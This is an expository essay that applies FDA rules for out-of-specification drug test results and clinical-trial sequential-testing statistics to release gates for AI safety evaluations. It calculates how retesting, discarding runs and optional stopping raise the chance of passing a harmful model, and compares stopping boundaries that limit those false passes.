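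FDA gives two examples of how an average can mislead, both with a specification of 90% to 110%. In the first, an initial result of 89% and retests of 90% and 91% average 90%, which passes even though the retests tend to confirm the initial result. In the second, results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they vary so much that they may all be unreliable. The agency therefore advises against averaging the original result with the retests.

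A company may still release a batch after a failing result that it can't explain. In an FDA example, a batch has an initial result of 89.5% and seven retests between 98.8% and 99.1%. The investigation finds no laboratory error, the production records look normal, and the other tests agree with the retests. The quality unit might then conclude that the first result did not reflect the quality of the batch. Ordinary measurement noise can't explain the first result, because it is more than nine points below retests that differ by at most 0.3 points. The company should keep looking for the error that its laboratory investigation missed.

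The company must keep complete data from every test, including results it has invalidated, with an explanation that the people involved have initialled and dated. After it rejects a batch, it may test the rejected material without limit to find the cause, because FDA restricts repeat testing only when it could lead to a release.

### The statisticians' objections

Steven Kuwahara, a quality-control consultant, makes the broadest case against these rules in BioPharm International's *A History of the OOS Problem* (2007). If a company sets its limits two standard deviations either side of the average, about 5% of results from a good product will fall outside them. Testing again is the obvious way to find out whether this has happened. Kuwahara argues that requiring staff to investigate first makes them look for the causes of random events and tempts them to blame laboratory errors. Repeated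 claims of laboratory error can then become another way of testing into compliance.

He is right that an investigation will often find nothing, but the first step takes little work. The laboratory talks to the analyst and checks the notebook, the calculations and the instrument. Wolin treated repeat tests on the same sample as part of the investigation. The laboratory should look for errors before it retests, because solutions spoil or get thrown away, and a laboratory that looked only after a retest had passed would have a strong motive to find an error.

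The rules have a gap that Kuwahara does not discuss. They require an investigation only after a failing result, so errors that produce a pass can go unnoticed, as they do when an AI developer examines only failed runs. FDA advises caution about low results that are still within the specification, and laboratories can inject reference solutions throughout a session to check that the instrument works, but these measures catch only some of the errors.

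Kuwahara also blames Wolin for an opinion that seven passes are needed to overcome one failure, which led some companies to adopt a "seven replicate rule". That criticism applies more to the companies than to the opinion, because Wolin offered the figure as a possibility in a footnote and said in the main text that an inflexible retesting rule is inappropriate.

Torbeck (2011), in *Out-of-Specification Sample-Size Confusion*, agrees that seven has little statistical justification and gives the usual formula for calculating a number instead:

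n = (t_α + t_β)² · S² / d²

S² is the variance of the measurements, d is the difference the retests should be able to detect, and the two t values come from the accepted risks of error in each direction. If the lower limit is 95%, a failing result of 89% gives d = 6 points and a result of 94.4% gives d = 0.6, so the milder failure needs roughly a hundred times as many retests. The company can't know d until it has seen the failing result, yet FDA tells it not to let the results determine the number of retests. Torbeck concludes that seven out of eight "may be as good as any". It would be better to write the formula itself into the procedure in advance and calculate how often the whole procedure, including the first test, would pass a bad batch.

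The objection to the rule on averages is stronger. LeBlond, Schofield and Altan (2005), in *Revisiting The Notion Of Singlet Testing Requirements*, argue that a requirement that every result pass is unattainable and discourages testing. If a limit is meant to control a batch's average strength, the average is the more informative statistic, and the company can control the variation between tablets with a separate limit. Wolin and FDA accept averages for some purposes, such as measurements on a well-mixed sample, but distrust an average that combines a failing result with its retests.

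*Calculating the Reportable Result from Retest Data* (Burgess, 2013) describes two ways to give a failing result weight without taking a simple average. In its example, the lower limit is 95%, the first result is 94.7%, and six retests fall between 96.1% and 98.0%. One method calculates a 95% confidence interval for the mean of all seven results. The lower end of that interval is above the limit, so the company may set the failing result aside and report the mean of the six retests, about 96.9%. The other method keeps all seven results but limits the influence of extreme values, and gives 96.64%. If the first result had been 92.7%, the interval would have extended below the limit and the company could not have set that result aside. Burgess considers this a disadvantage, but for a safety decision it seems right that a worse failure is harder to dismiss.

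Wolin's rule against outlier tests for chemical assays is sound, but his reasoning was weak. The official compendium of drug standards allows outlier tests for biological assays and does not mention chemical ones, and Wolin took the omission as a prohibition. Kuwahara compares this to banning geometry because the compendium never mentions it. FDA now gives a better reason, that an outlier test can show that a value is extreme but not why.

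Strict rules can also reduce the amount of testing. In Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented*, the former FDA compliance official Joel Davis warns that companies may drop tests they are not required to run, because they fear inspectors will misinterpret the results.

### Applying the rules to a failed safety evaluation

Most steps of the drug procedure have a counterpart in a safety evaluation. In the table, "harness" means the software that sends the prompts to the model and scores the answers.

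| Drug testing | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Batch | Candidate |
| Laboratory error | Fault in the harness, such as a grader that misreads answers |
| Injecting the same solution again | Rescoring the saved responses |
| Retest of the same sample | Rerun on the same prompts |
| New sample from the batch | Run on new prompts |
| Fault in production | Harmful behaviour that the model really has |

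A developer who followed the drug procedure would save every response from the failed run and check the harness, settings and grader before generating new ones. If the logs showed a fault that could have caused the result, the developer would fix it, rerun the evaluation and keep both sets of results. If they showed no such fault, the failed run would count in the release decision regardless of later results. An engineer who noticed a wrong setting during a run would stop the run instead of waiting for the score. Once the developer had accepted that the candidate failed, it could rerun the evaluation as often as it liked to find out why.

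The rule against resampling applies less well to AI evaluations. A chemist can usually assume that a well-mixed sample represents the batch, so testing a new sample after a failure mostly gives the batch another chance to pass. Rerunning an AI evaluation on the same prompts can't show whether the choice of prompts was unlucky, so a developer with an unexplained failure has a better reason than a drug manufacturer to test a new sample. The old results should still count alongside the new ones.

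Chance failures are also much more common in safety evaluations than in drug testing. In FDA's example, seven retests agreed to within 0.3 points, and an unexplained failure was rare. A candidate with a 2% harmful rate fails the strict gate 37% of the time, and most investigations of those failures would find nothing wrong. The number of retests allowed after a fruitless investigation therefore matters a great deal. The table shows the effect of three possible rules that apply only if the first run fails.

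| True harmful rate | No retest | One retest, which must pass | Two retests, both must pass | Seven retests, all must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 62.9% | 86.2% | 77.6% | 64.3% |
| 3% | 28.1% | 48.3% | 33.8% | 28.1% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 5.2% | 2.7% | 2.6% |

*Probability that a candidate eventually passes the strict gate under each retesting rule, with fresh prompts in every run.*

Requiring two retests to both pass keeps the chance of a false pass within the error budget, which a single retest does not, and raises the 2% candidate's chance of release by about 15 points. Requiring seven barely raises any candidate's chance, because a candidate that fails more than a third of its runs will seldom pass seven in a row. A good drug batch can easily pass seven in a row because chemical assays are so precise. The number of retests has to be based on how noisy the particular test is, as Torbeck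 and Kuwahara both say.

All three rules waste information because they reduce each run to a pass or a fail. Pooling the results of a number of runs fixed in advance avoids this, but FDA's advice against averaging, applied literally, would rule it out. However, LeBlond and colleagues describe cases where the average is the right statistic, and a release gate that limits the average harmful rate is one of them. FDA's concern about hidden variation still applies to the mix of prompts. If a run of 200 prompts includes 20 on one subject, and those 20 produce all 10 of the run's harmful responses, the overall rate is 5% but the rate on that subject is 50%. A developer can address this by setting a separate limit for each subject, much as drug manufacturers test both the average dose and the variation between tablets.

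The comparison no longer holds when the developer changes the model. The material in a finished batch is fixed, so further tests only measure it. A manufacturer may sometimes rework a batch, for example by remixing an uneven powder, and the reworked material must then meet the specification. Wolin accepted occasional remixing but regarded frequent remixing as a sign of a faulty manufacturing process. AI developers routinely modify models that fail, and they can look at the failed prompts when they do. Further training on those prompts can remove the harmful responses to them but leave similar responses to other prompts, whereas remixing a powder can't make only the sampled portion pass.

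## Stopping as soon as the running score passes

A developer who can see the running score after every response can get a second chance at the release gate without starting a second run. They can stop the test as soon as the score meets the limit, or add more prompts if it doesn't. This form of optional stopping keeps every response, so it usually raises the chance of a false pass by less than rerunning the evaluation and discarding the failed runs. The size of the increase depends on when the developer starts checking the score and how the gate's limit is set.

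### One growing sample instead of separate runs

Suppose the developer tests the model with a 7% harmful rate on 200 prompts. If it fails the plain gate, the developer adds 200 prompts and compares all 400 responses with the 5% limit, which allows 20 harmful ones. A model that failed the first look already has at least 11. The second total includes the first 200 responses, so luck at the first look carries over to the second. The two totals have a correlation of 0.71 (in general √(n₁/n₂) for totals after n₁ and n₂ responses). The model passes at one of the two looks 18.5% of the time, compared with 30.5% for two separate runs. A third look, after 600 responses, raises the pass rate to only 19.0%, compared with 42.0% for three separate runs.

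Later looks add little because the running score settles towards the true rate. Even a developer who looks after every response from the 200th onwards and never gives up passes this model only 24.8% of the time. To calculate this, count each harmless response as one step up and each harmful one as 19 steps down, so that the running share is 5% or less whenever the position is zero or above. The chance ρ that the 7% model ever climbs one step above its present position satisfies

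ρ = 0.93 + 0.07 · ρ²⁰,

because a harmful response leaves it 20 steps short of the target. The solution is ρ = 0.963. A model with 11 harmful responses in the first 200 is 20 steps short and recovers with probability ρ²⁰, or 47%. With 12 it recovers 22% of the time.

| How the developer tests the 7% model | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|
| One look, after 1,000 responses | 0.6% |
| One look, after 200 responses | 16.6% |
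| A look after every 200 responses, up to 1,000 | about 19% |
| A look after every response from the 200th, without end | 24.8% |
| Five separate runs of 200, keeping any pass | 59.7% |
| A look after every response from the 20th, without end | 73.4% |

*Chance that a model with a 7% harmful rate passes the plain gate, with fresh prompts throughout.*

The last row shows the danger of checking the score early. One harmful response in the first 20 is exactly 5%, and the 7% model produces one or none 58.7% of the time. A developer who stops there has in effect replaced a 200-prompt test with a 20-prompt test. Requiring a minimum sample size prevents this.

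Checking the running score and stopping early to fail a model cannot create a false pass. For example, if the limit is 10 harmful responses in 200 prompts and the model gives its 11th on the 120th prompt, it can no longer pass, so the developer can stop there without changing the verdict.

### Repeated significance tests

A gate that requires statistical significance has a different problem from the plain gate, because its limit on the score moves as the sample grows instead of staying fixed. Medical statisticians calculated the size of this problem for clinical trials, where doctors may want to check results as patients complete treatment.

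Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated how often a trial of two equally good treatments produces a significant difference if the investigators test at the 5% level each time they check the data and stop at the first significant result. McPherson (1974) summarized the main figures for doctors in a two-page note in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Testing ten times raises the chance of a false finding from 5% to nearly 20%.

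| Number of looks or runs | Looks at one growing sample | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 99.4% |

*Chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level. The middle column assumes normally distributed measurements and equally spaced looks.*

A recent simulation is consistent with the last row. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a two-group study with 100 looks and found a false result in 37.6% of studies. An e-value method built for continuous checking kept the figure at 2.2%.

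Yes-or-no data, such as harmful and harmless responses, give lower error rates. The Statistics in Seattle blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* simulates the part of the 1969 paper that covers such data. With a true rate of one half and a look after every observation, a nominal 5% error rate rises to about 17% by 50 observations, 23% by 100 and 26% by 150. The rates are lower because counts are whole numbers, which puts the error rate of a single look well below 5% at most sample sizes, and because the first few observations can't give a significant result at all.

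The trial calculations count false findings in either direction, whereas a false pass at a release gate is an error in only one direction. Even so, the strict gate exceeds its 5% significance level by the second look. At that level, it allows up to 4 harmful responses in 200 at the first look and 12 in 400 at the second. A model with a harmful rate of exactly 5% meets the first limit 2.6% of the time, the second 3.6% of the time, and at least one of them 5.2% of the time. McPherson's remedy was to set a stricter significance level for every look (1.07% for ten looks), which trial designers later refined into adjusted boundaries.

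### Why unlimited testing defeats a fixed significance level

The middle column of the table rises more and more slowly, but it approaches 100%. A tester who can keep collecting data indefinitely will eventually get a significant result at any fixed significance level, even though the null hypothesis is true.

The reason lies in how the test measures surprise. For a model with a harmful rate of exactly 5%, let H be the number of harmful responses among n. The test uses the standardised score

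Z = (H − 0.05n) / √(n · 0.05 · 0.95),

which is the distance of the count from its expected value, in standard deviations. A significant result at the one-sided 5% level means, roughly, that Z falls below −1.645. The running share of harmful responses settles at 5%, but Z never settles. Each time the sample grows a hundredfold, the old responses make up only 1% of the new total, and Z has an almost fresh chance to cross the line. Because there is no limit to the number of such chances, a crossing is certain.

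A theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm shows that the largest swings of Z, in either direction, grow like √(2 ln ln n), which eventually exceeds any fixed number. But the growth is extremely slow. The expression is about 2.3 at a million responses and 2.6 at a trillion, and it reaches 3 only at about 10³⁹. For a strict threshold, the fact that a false finding is certain eventually therefore matters little in practice, and a developer with a limited budget should worry about the first few dozen looks.

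Also, among models that should fail, only one exactly at the limit is certain to pass eventually. If the true rate is higher, Z drifts upwards, away from the passing region, so the model may never pass. With unlimited looks, the plain gate eventually passes a model at exactly 5%, but it passes the 7% model only 24.8% of the time if the looks begin at 200 responses. Among models that should fail, those at or just above the limit therefore gain most from continued testing.

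### The argument that the stopping rule is irrelevant

Many statisticians reject the premise of these calculations. In their view, the strength of the evidence depends on the results, not on what the tester would have done if the results had been different.

Consider two testers who each record 4 harmful responses in 200. One had planned to stop at 200 prompts. The other had planned to stop at the fourth harmful response, which happened to be the 200th. If the harmful rate is p, the probabilities of their results are

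C(200, 4) · p⁴ · (1 − p)¹⁹⁶ and C(199, 3) · p⁴ · (1 − p)¹⁹⁶.

The first probability is 50 times the second for every value of p, so the two results favour any harmful rate over any other by the same factor. But a significance test of the hypothesis that the harmful rate is 5% gives the first tester a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the hypothesis is true) of 2.6% and the second tester 0.9%. The same 200 responses appear to give the second tester much stronger evidence of safety only because the testers had different private plans for when to stop.

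The likelihood principle rules out such differences. It holds that all the evidence in a set of results lies in how probable each hypothesis makes them, and that constant factors such as the 50 don't matter. Anscombe (1963) applied the principle to medicine in a review of Armitage's book *Sequential Medical Trials*. He argued that error rates calculated over repeated trials are the wrong way to interpret the data from a single trial. Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963) concluded that it is proper to collect data "until a point has been proven or disproven", or until the money or patience runs out.

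Bayesian statistics follows the principle automatically. A Bayesian multiplies the prior odds, which express how much more probable one hypothesis is than another before the test, by the Bayes factor. The Bayes factor is the probability of the results under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) shows why the stopping rule doesn't affect it. Given the results, the rule determines whether testing stops at that point, so the probability of stopping there is 1 under both hypotheses and cancels.

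The statistician George Barnard gave another argument for ignoring the stopping rule, which is that it depends on what the experimenter intended, and those who judge the experiment can't know that. Leonard Savage recalled hearing from Barnard in 1952 that the stopping rule doesn't affect the evidence. He thought the idea scandalous then, but later came to think it obviously right. Savage never relied on the argument about intentions, and it is the weakest part of the case, because a regulator can require developers to file a stopping rule before testing begins.

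### Reasoning to a foregone conclusion

Armitage answered Savage at a meeting in London in 1959, and *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962) records the discussion. He agreed that Bayesian conclusions do not depend on the stopping rule, but saw this as a flaw. If someone deliberately stopped when the results had moved far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". He also asked whether a Bayesian tester could be sure of reaching any desired conclusion by testing for long enough, as a tester using significance levels can.

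Savage replied with the example of an urn that contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Someone who wants to prove that the urn is mostly red draws balls, replacing each one, until the evidence for red is at least 10 to 1. Each red ball multiplies the odds by 3 and each black one divides them by 3, so red has to lead by three balls, which gives 27 to 1. If the urn is mostly black, the chance of ever reaching that lead is 1 in 27, no matter how many balls are drawn.

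Evidence that favors a false hypothesis over the true one by at least 20 to 1 turns up at most 5% of the time, whatever the stopping rule. Any sequence of results that favors one hypothesis over another by a factor of at least K is at least K times as probable under the first as under the second. The probabilities of all such sequences under the first hypothesis can't add up to more than 1, so under the second they can't add up to more than 1/K, which is 5% when K is 20.

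Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996), in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, explained the reason for this and its limits. The probability a Bayesian assigns to a hypothesis after a test, averaged over all possible results, equals the probability they assigned before it. Someone who thinks a model is 50% likely to be acceptable can't design a test that is certain to raise this to 60%, because the average would then exceed 50%. This guarantee can fail if the prior is not an ordinary probability distribution, such as one spread evenly over an infinite range. Such priors are popular because they seem neutral.

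Armitage had asked Savage about a case of this kind. Suppose the hypothesis is that a quantity is positive, and the prior spreads its probability broadly around zero. Averaged over the negative values, the chance of reaching misleading odds of 10 to 1 is at most one in ten. But Savage conceded that if the true value is only very slightly negative, a determined tester is almost sure to reach those odds. He considered this harmless, since anyone with such a prior was confident from the start that the value was not so close to zero. That confidence may be misplaced at a release gate, because a developer who adjusts a model until it just fails, or just passes, produces candidates close to the limit.

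David Cox objected that the Bayesian calculation is not the same as testing whether the data fit the null hypothesis. A broad prior partly settles that question in advance, because it makes values very near the hypothesis improbable before any data arrive. Barnard had by then narrowed his claim to say that the stopping rule is irrelevant when choosing among stated alternatives but matters when testing a single hypothesis with no stated alternative. His example was someone who sets out to demonstrate extrasensory perception and keeps running trials until the result reaches a level of one in ten thousand. The useful evidence is then the number of trials needed, and a large number makes the result weak. A release gate falls under Barnard's first case, because acceptable and unacceptable harmful rates are stated alternatives.

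### What the Bayesian view permits at a release gate

A gate can compare two rates of harmful responses, an acceptable 2% and an unacceptable 5%. Each harmless response multiplies the odds in favour of 2% by 0.98/0.95, or 1.032, and each harmful one multiplies them by 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. The developer checks the odds after every response and releases the model if they reach 20 to 1. A model that gives no harmful responses passes after 97 responses, and each harmful response adds about 30 to the number needed. A model with a 5% rate passes at most 5% of the time even if testing never ends, and models with higher rates pass less often. A model with a 2% rate always passes eventually, after about 250 responses on average. The strict gate, which tests 200 responses, fails that model 37% of the time.

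This is a large improvement, and the developer doesn't have to announce a number of looks in advance. The guarantee holds because the comparison uses a single unacceptable rate, at the edge of the unacceptable range. A Bayesian who spreads a prior over all the unacceptable rates may lose the guarantee. Suppose the prior for unacceptable models is uniform from 5% to 100%, the prior for acceptable ones is uniform from 0% to 5%, and the two groups start with equal odds. The Bayes factor reaches 22 to 1 in favour of "acceptable" after only 14 harmless responses. A model with a 7% harmful rate gives 14 harmless responses in a row 36% of the time. The average chance over the whole unacceptable range is about 3%, which is within the 1-in-20 bound, but most of that range is made up of rates such as 20%, 50% or 90%, and no developer would submit a model that harmful.

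Hendriksen and colleagues separate three claims that people make when they say Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping:

- The conclusion from a given set of results is the same under every stopping rule.
- The odds are calibrated, so that among all the tests that end with odds of 10 to 1, the favoured hypothesis is true ten times as often as its rival.
- The chance of a false finding stays within a stated limit.

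All three hold when the prior is fixed in advance and the null hypothesis is a single value. If the null hypothesis covers many values, as "a harmful rate of 5% or more" does, the limit on false findings generally holds only on average over the prior, though they prove that it holds for every value in some special cases, such as a test of an average when the spread of the measurements is unknown. They advise caution with Bayesian tests in high-stakes decisions, where most researchers want a limit that holds for every value.

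Calibration depends just as much on the prior. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, extended a simulation that the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder had used to defend optional stopping. Rouder drew the size of the true effect at random from the prior and sampled until the odds reached 10 to 1 or he had 25 observations, and the odds remained calibrated. De Heide and Grünwald kept a common default prior but fixed the true effect at one plausible value, that of a fertiliser that makes wheat grow to 1.3 metres instead of 1. Calibration was slightly off with a fixed sample size and much worse with optional stopping, where the odds in tests that stopped early were considerably higher than the results justified.

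They argue that nobody believes such default priors literally. The prior in their test gives more than a one-in-twenty chance that a new fertiliser adds six metres or more to the height of maize. Other default priors depend on the planned sample size or the stopping rule, and even the first claim fails for those. Only someone whose prior matches their beliefs can ignore the stopping rule, and a developer and a regulator are unlikely to share a prior.

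Supporters of the likelihood principle are right that the stopping rule doesn't change what one set of results implies about one model. But a release gate is a policy that a developer applies to many candidates, and the developer gains when they pass. The public needs to know how often that policy releases unacceptable models, and critics are right that this depends on the stopping rule. Comparing 2% with 5% addresses both points, since it gives the same answer under every stopping rule and also limits false passes.

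Even a Bayesian who accepts optional stopping has to count every result, because the likelihood principle applies to all the data. Suppose a developer tests a model in three runs of 200 prompts, which give 9, 12 and 4 harmful responses, and reports only the last run. On its own, that run favours a 2% rate of harmful responses over a 5% rate by 11 to 1. But the first run favours 5% by 10 to 1, and the second favours it by more than 170 to 1. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 150 to 1 in favour of 5%.

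Restarting the count has the same effect as discarding runs. If the developer abandons a test whose odds look poor and begins again at even odds, each restart gives the 5% model a new chance of up to 5% of passing, and its total chance over five attempts is up to 22.6%. Armitage's warning about being misled therefore applies when results are hidden, even for people who reject it when all results are known.

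### Stopping when the estimate is precise

A tester can also save money by stopping for a reason other than a good score. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released a tool for this called optstop, which Pilditch (2026) describes in *Knowing When to Stop*. While an evaluation runs, optstop calculates a credible interval, the range that contains the AI model's true average score with a given probability (97% by default) according to a Bayesian statistical model. It stops the evaluation when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. It also stops when the interval has almost stopped narrowing, because more responses would then add little.

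The tool applies these rules to repeated answers to a single prompt and to answers across a group of prompts, such as one model's answers on one benchmark. Pilditch tested it on three kinds of score (right or wrong, graded on a scale, and continuous), each at low, middle and high levels of performance. Each of the nine settings had about 200 prompts with 10 answers to each. The evaluations ran to the end while the software recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the answers, and 81% on average. The shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 points at most.

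These savings came from sampling ten answers per prompt on public tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing. An evaluation that samples each prompt once can save less, as Pilditch acknowledges. Some settings stopped after 54 to 142 answers, so many of the 200 prompts never ran. This matters little for an average score on a uniform benchmark. In a safety evaluation, the skipped prompts might include the only ones on a dangerous subject, so a developer should define a separate group for each subject.

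Stopping once the interval around the score is narrow enough removes the motive to stop at a favourable moment, but the stopping point still depends on the score. Yes-or-no scores vary less when the harmful rate is near zero, so the interval narrows sooner. By the usual approximation for independent responses, an interval 5 points wide takes about 150 responses if the observed harmful rate is 2%, 360 if it is 5% and 490 if it is 7%. The evaluation of a borderline model will therefore end earlier if the model starts with a lucky streak than if it starts badly. An interval that wide may also contain the release limit, in which case the estimate is precise enough to report but doesn't show that the model is acceptable.

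Pilditch defends the method on the principle that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the stopping rule. He notes that this principle doesn't strictly cover the calculation for single prompts, whose prior changes with the data, whereas the decision to stop a whole group uses a fixed prior. But a fixed prior doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a simulation with moderate variation between prompts, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, and Pilditch states that the method guarantees the interval's width but not its coverage. A gate that passed a model whenever the whole interval lay below the limit could therefore produce more false passes than the stated probability suggests.

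When successes are rare, a long series of failures can make the success rate look precisely zero. To guard against this, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by 5 before comparing it with the target if the estimated rate is below 1%, so the interval must in effect be 1 percentage point wide instead of 5. Pilditch tested this on simulated data with a success rate of about 0.65%. The software stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7% without the safeguard, but continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it.

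That experiment switched the safeguard on for estimates below 10%, but the released version does so only below 1%. An early estimate of 2.7% would be above the released threshold, so the default settings might not have prevented the early stop. The safeguard also applies only to low success rates. If an evaluation scores harmless responses as successes, a model with a 0.5% harmful rate has a 99.5% success rate, and the safeguard never applies. For it to apply, the developer has to score harmful responses as successes.

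AISI's announcement of the tool, *Optimal stopping*, recommends introducing it gradually. Evaluators can first apply it to finished evaluations, then let it record its decisions during a full run, and only then let it stop runs. The software logs every stopping decision with its reason, so an outsider can check whether an evaluation ended because the estimate was precise.

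## Looks planned in advance, as in clinical trials

Doctors running a clinical trial often need to look at the results before it ends, because many of their patients may be receiving the worse treatment. But running an unadjusted test at every look exceeds the error budget. Suppose a developer checks a candidate after every 200 responses, up to 1,000, and each time applies the strict gate's limit for a single test of that size (4, 12, 20, 29 and 38 harmful responses). A model with a harmful rate of exactly 5% then passes at one of the five looks nearly 10% of the time, about twice the error budget.

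Trial statisticians solve this by planning a small number of looks and requiring stronger evidence at each one than a single test would require. They call this a group sequential design, because the results arrive in groups and the trial can stop after any group. The evidence required at each look is called the boundary. At a release gate, it is how many standard deviations below the count expected from a model that responds harmfully 5% of the time the count of harmful responses must fall. A single test at the 5% significance level has a boundary of 1.645.

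### Pocock's constant boundary

Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in the Design and Analysis of Clinical Trials*, argued that trials of fixed size are unethical when patients join one after another, and that checking after every patient is often impracticable. In his design, the investigators fix the number of looks, the equal group size and the overall false-positive rate in advance. After each group, they calculate the standardised score from all the data so far and compare it with the same constant. For five looks and an overall one-sided false-positive rate of 5%, the constant is 2.12, which amounts to testing at the 1.7% level each time.

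For the gate with five looks, the constant sets the passing limits at 3 harmful responses in 200, 10 in 400, 18 in 600, 26 in 800 and 35 in 1,000. A good candidate with a 2% harmful rate passes at the first look 43% of the time and needs about 350 responses on average.

Looking early makes the final threshold stricter. A candidate that finishes with 36, 37 or 38 harmful responses out of 1,000 fails, though it would pass a single test of that size. A candidate with a 3% harmful rate passes about 87% of the time, compared with 94% in the single test. Trial designers make up for the lower chance of passing by planning a larger trial. At the usual one-sided level of 2.5%, where the constant is 2.41, a trial with five looks and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect needs a maximum size about 21% larger than a trial with no early looks. It reaches that size only if it never stops early.

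### O'Brien and Fleming's sliding boundary

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary in 1979 that is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. The investigators again fix the number of looks, their spacing and the error budget. At look k of K, the standardised score must reach

C · √(K/k),

where C is 1.75 for five looks at the one-sided 5% level. The first look requires 3.92 standard deviations, which a treatment with no effect reaches about once in 23,000 trials. The last requires 1.75, only slightly more than a single test.

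The rule is simpler when written as a count of harmful responses. The standard deviation of the count grows with the square root of the sample size, and the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so the required gap between the observed and expected counts is the same at every look. For the 5% gate, this gap is 12.07 responses. A candidate therefore needs at least 13 fewer harmful responses than a model with a 5% harmful response rate would average, so it can have at most 7 in 400, 17 in 600, 27 in 800 or 37 in 1,000. No candidate can pass at the first look, because a 5% model averages only 10 harmful responses by then.

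Under the assumptions that raise the maximum sample size of Pocock's design by 21%, O'Brien and Fleming's design raises it by about 3%. When the treatment is very good, it reduces the number of patients needed by less than Pocock's does, because it rarely stops early. Many investigators accept that trade, since a trial that ends after a few months leaves little evidence about long-term effects. The design also avoids an awkward outcome of Pocock's rule, in which a trial that runs to the end must be reported as a failure even though its result would be significant in an ordinary test. According to Gluud and Thorlund (2025) in the James Lind Library, statisticians argued for two decades over which boundary was best, and most came to favour conservative ones such as O'Brien and Fleming's only in the late 1990s or early 2000s.

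### Spending the error budget over time

Both designs require the number of looks to be set in advance, but real trials often can't keep to a schedule. Patients may join more slowly than expected, or the people reviewing the data may decide to meet more often. *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983) removed this requirement by fixing the rate at which a trial uses up its allowed probability of a false positive.

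Before seeing any data, the investigators choose a function α*(t), where t is the fraction of the planned sample collected so far and α*(t) is how much of the error budget α the trial may have used by then. The function starts at 0 and reaches α at t = 1. At each look, the investigators calculate how much of the budget has become available since the last look. They then set the boundary so that, if the treatment has no effect, the probability of crossing it for the first time at this look equals that amount. The calculation depends on the times of the past and present looks, but not on those of future looks.

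Lan and DeMets discuss three functions, in which Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2:

- 2 − 2Φ(z/√t), which imitates O'Brien and Fleming and uses less than 0.6 percentage points of a 5% budget by the halfway mark;
- α · ln(1 + (e − 1)t), which imitates Pocock and uses 62% of the budget by then;
- α · t, which uses the budget at a constant rate.

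| Boundary | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 3.92 | 2.77 | 2.26 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Lan–DeMets, O'Brien–Fleming type | 4.23 | 2.89 | 2.30 | 1.96 | 1.74 |
| Lan–DeMets, Pocock type | 2.18 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 2.09 | 2.07 |
| Lan–DeMets, constant rate | 2.33 | 2.22 | 2.12 | 2.03 | 1.96 |

*Boundaries that Lan and DeMets published for five equally spaced looks, in standard deviations, with a one-sided error budget of 5%.*

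The extra sample size needed depends on the spending function and is close to that of the design the function imitates. The Pocock type tends to stop trials earlier but is less likely to detect a real effect. The O'Brien–Fleming type can be extremely strict at the start, so Lan and DeMets suggest capping the early boundaries at a value such as 3.5. With five looks, the cap hardly changes the later boundaries.

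Developers can choose when to look, but the calculation assumes that the results don't influence when the next look happens. A developer who sees a candidate just miss the limit and schedules another look 20 responses later, hoping for a short lucky streak, breaks that assumption. The planned total also has to stay fixed, because t is a fraction of that total.

### Exact limits for a gate with five looks

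These boundaries assume normally distributed data. Pocock found in simulations that his results could be adapted to other kinds of data, but the approximation is poor when the expected count is small. A model that responds harmfully 5% of the time gives an average of 10 harmful responses in 200, and a run with none is 3.24 standard deviations below that average. Under the normal approximation, the probability of a result that low is 0.06%. The true probability is 0.95²⁰⁰, or 0.0035%, which is about 17 times smaller.

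A developer can avoid the approximation by calculating binomial probabilities directly. The O'Brien–Fleming type of spending function suits a release gate because it makes an early pass hard. At each look, the developer finds the highest limit that keeps a 5% model's total probability of having passed by then within the part of the error budget available so far.

At the first look, the function allows about 0.001%. A 5% model gives a clean run more often than that, so even a candidate with no harmful responses can't pass yet. At the second look, the function allows 0.19%. A 5% model gives 8 or fewer harmful responses in 400 with probability 0.17%, and 9 or fewer with probability 0.42%, so the limit is 8. From the third look on, the developer adds the probability that the model met an earlier limit but would miss the current one. At 600 responses, a limit of 17 brings the total to 0.70%, while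 18 would bring it to 1.19%, over the 1.14% allowed, so the limit is 17.

| Responses so far | Error budget available | Exact limit | Budget used | Limit from the normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.001% | no pass possible | 0 | no pass possible |
| 400 | 0.19% | 8 | 0.17% | 7 |
| 600 | 1.14% | 17 | 0.70% | 17 |
| 800 | 2.84% | 28 | 2.83% | 27 |
| 1,000 | 5.00% | 37 | 4.2% | 38 |

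*Harmful responses allowed at each look under an O'Brien–Fleming type of spending function. The last column converts the published Lan–DeMets boundary into counts.*

The normal approximation is stricter than necessary at two of the early looks and too loose at the last one. Here the errors happen to offset each other, and the approximate limits pass a 5% model 4.8% of the time. A developer who combined the exact early limits with a final limit of 38 would pass it 5.2% of the time, which exceeds the budget.

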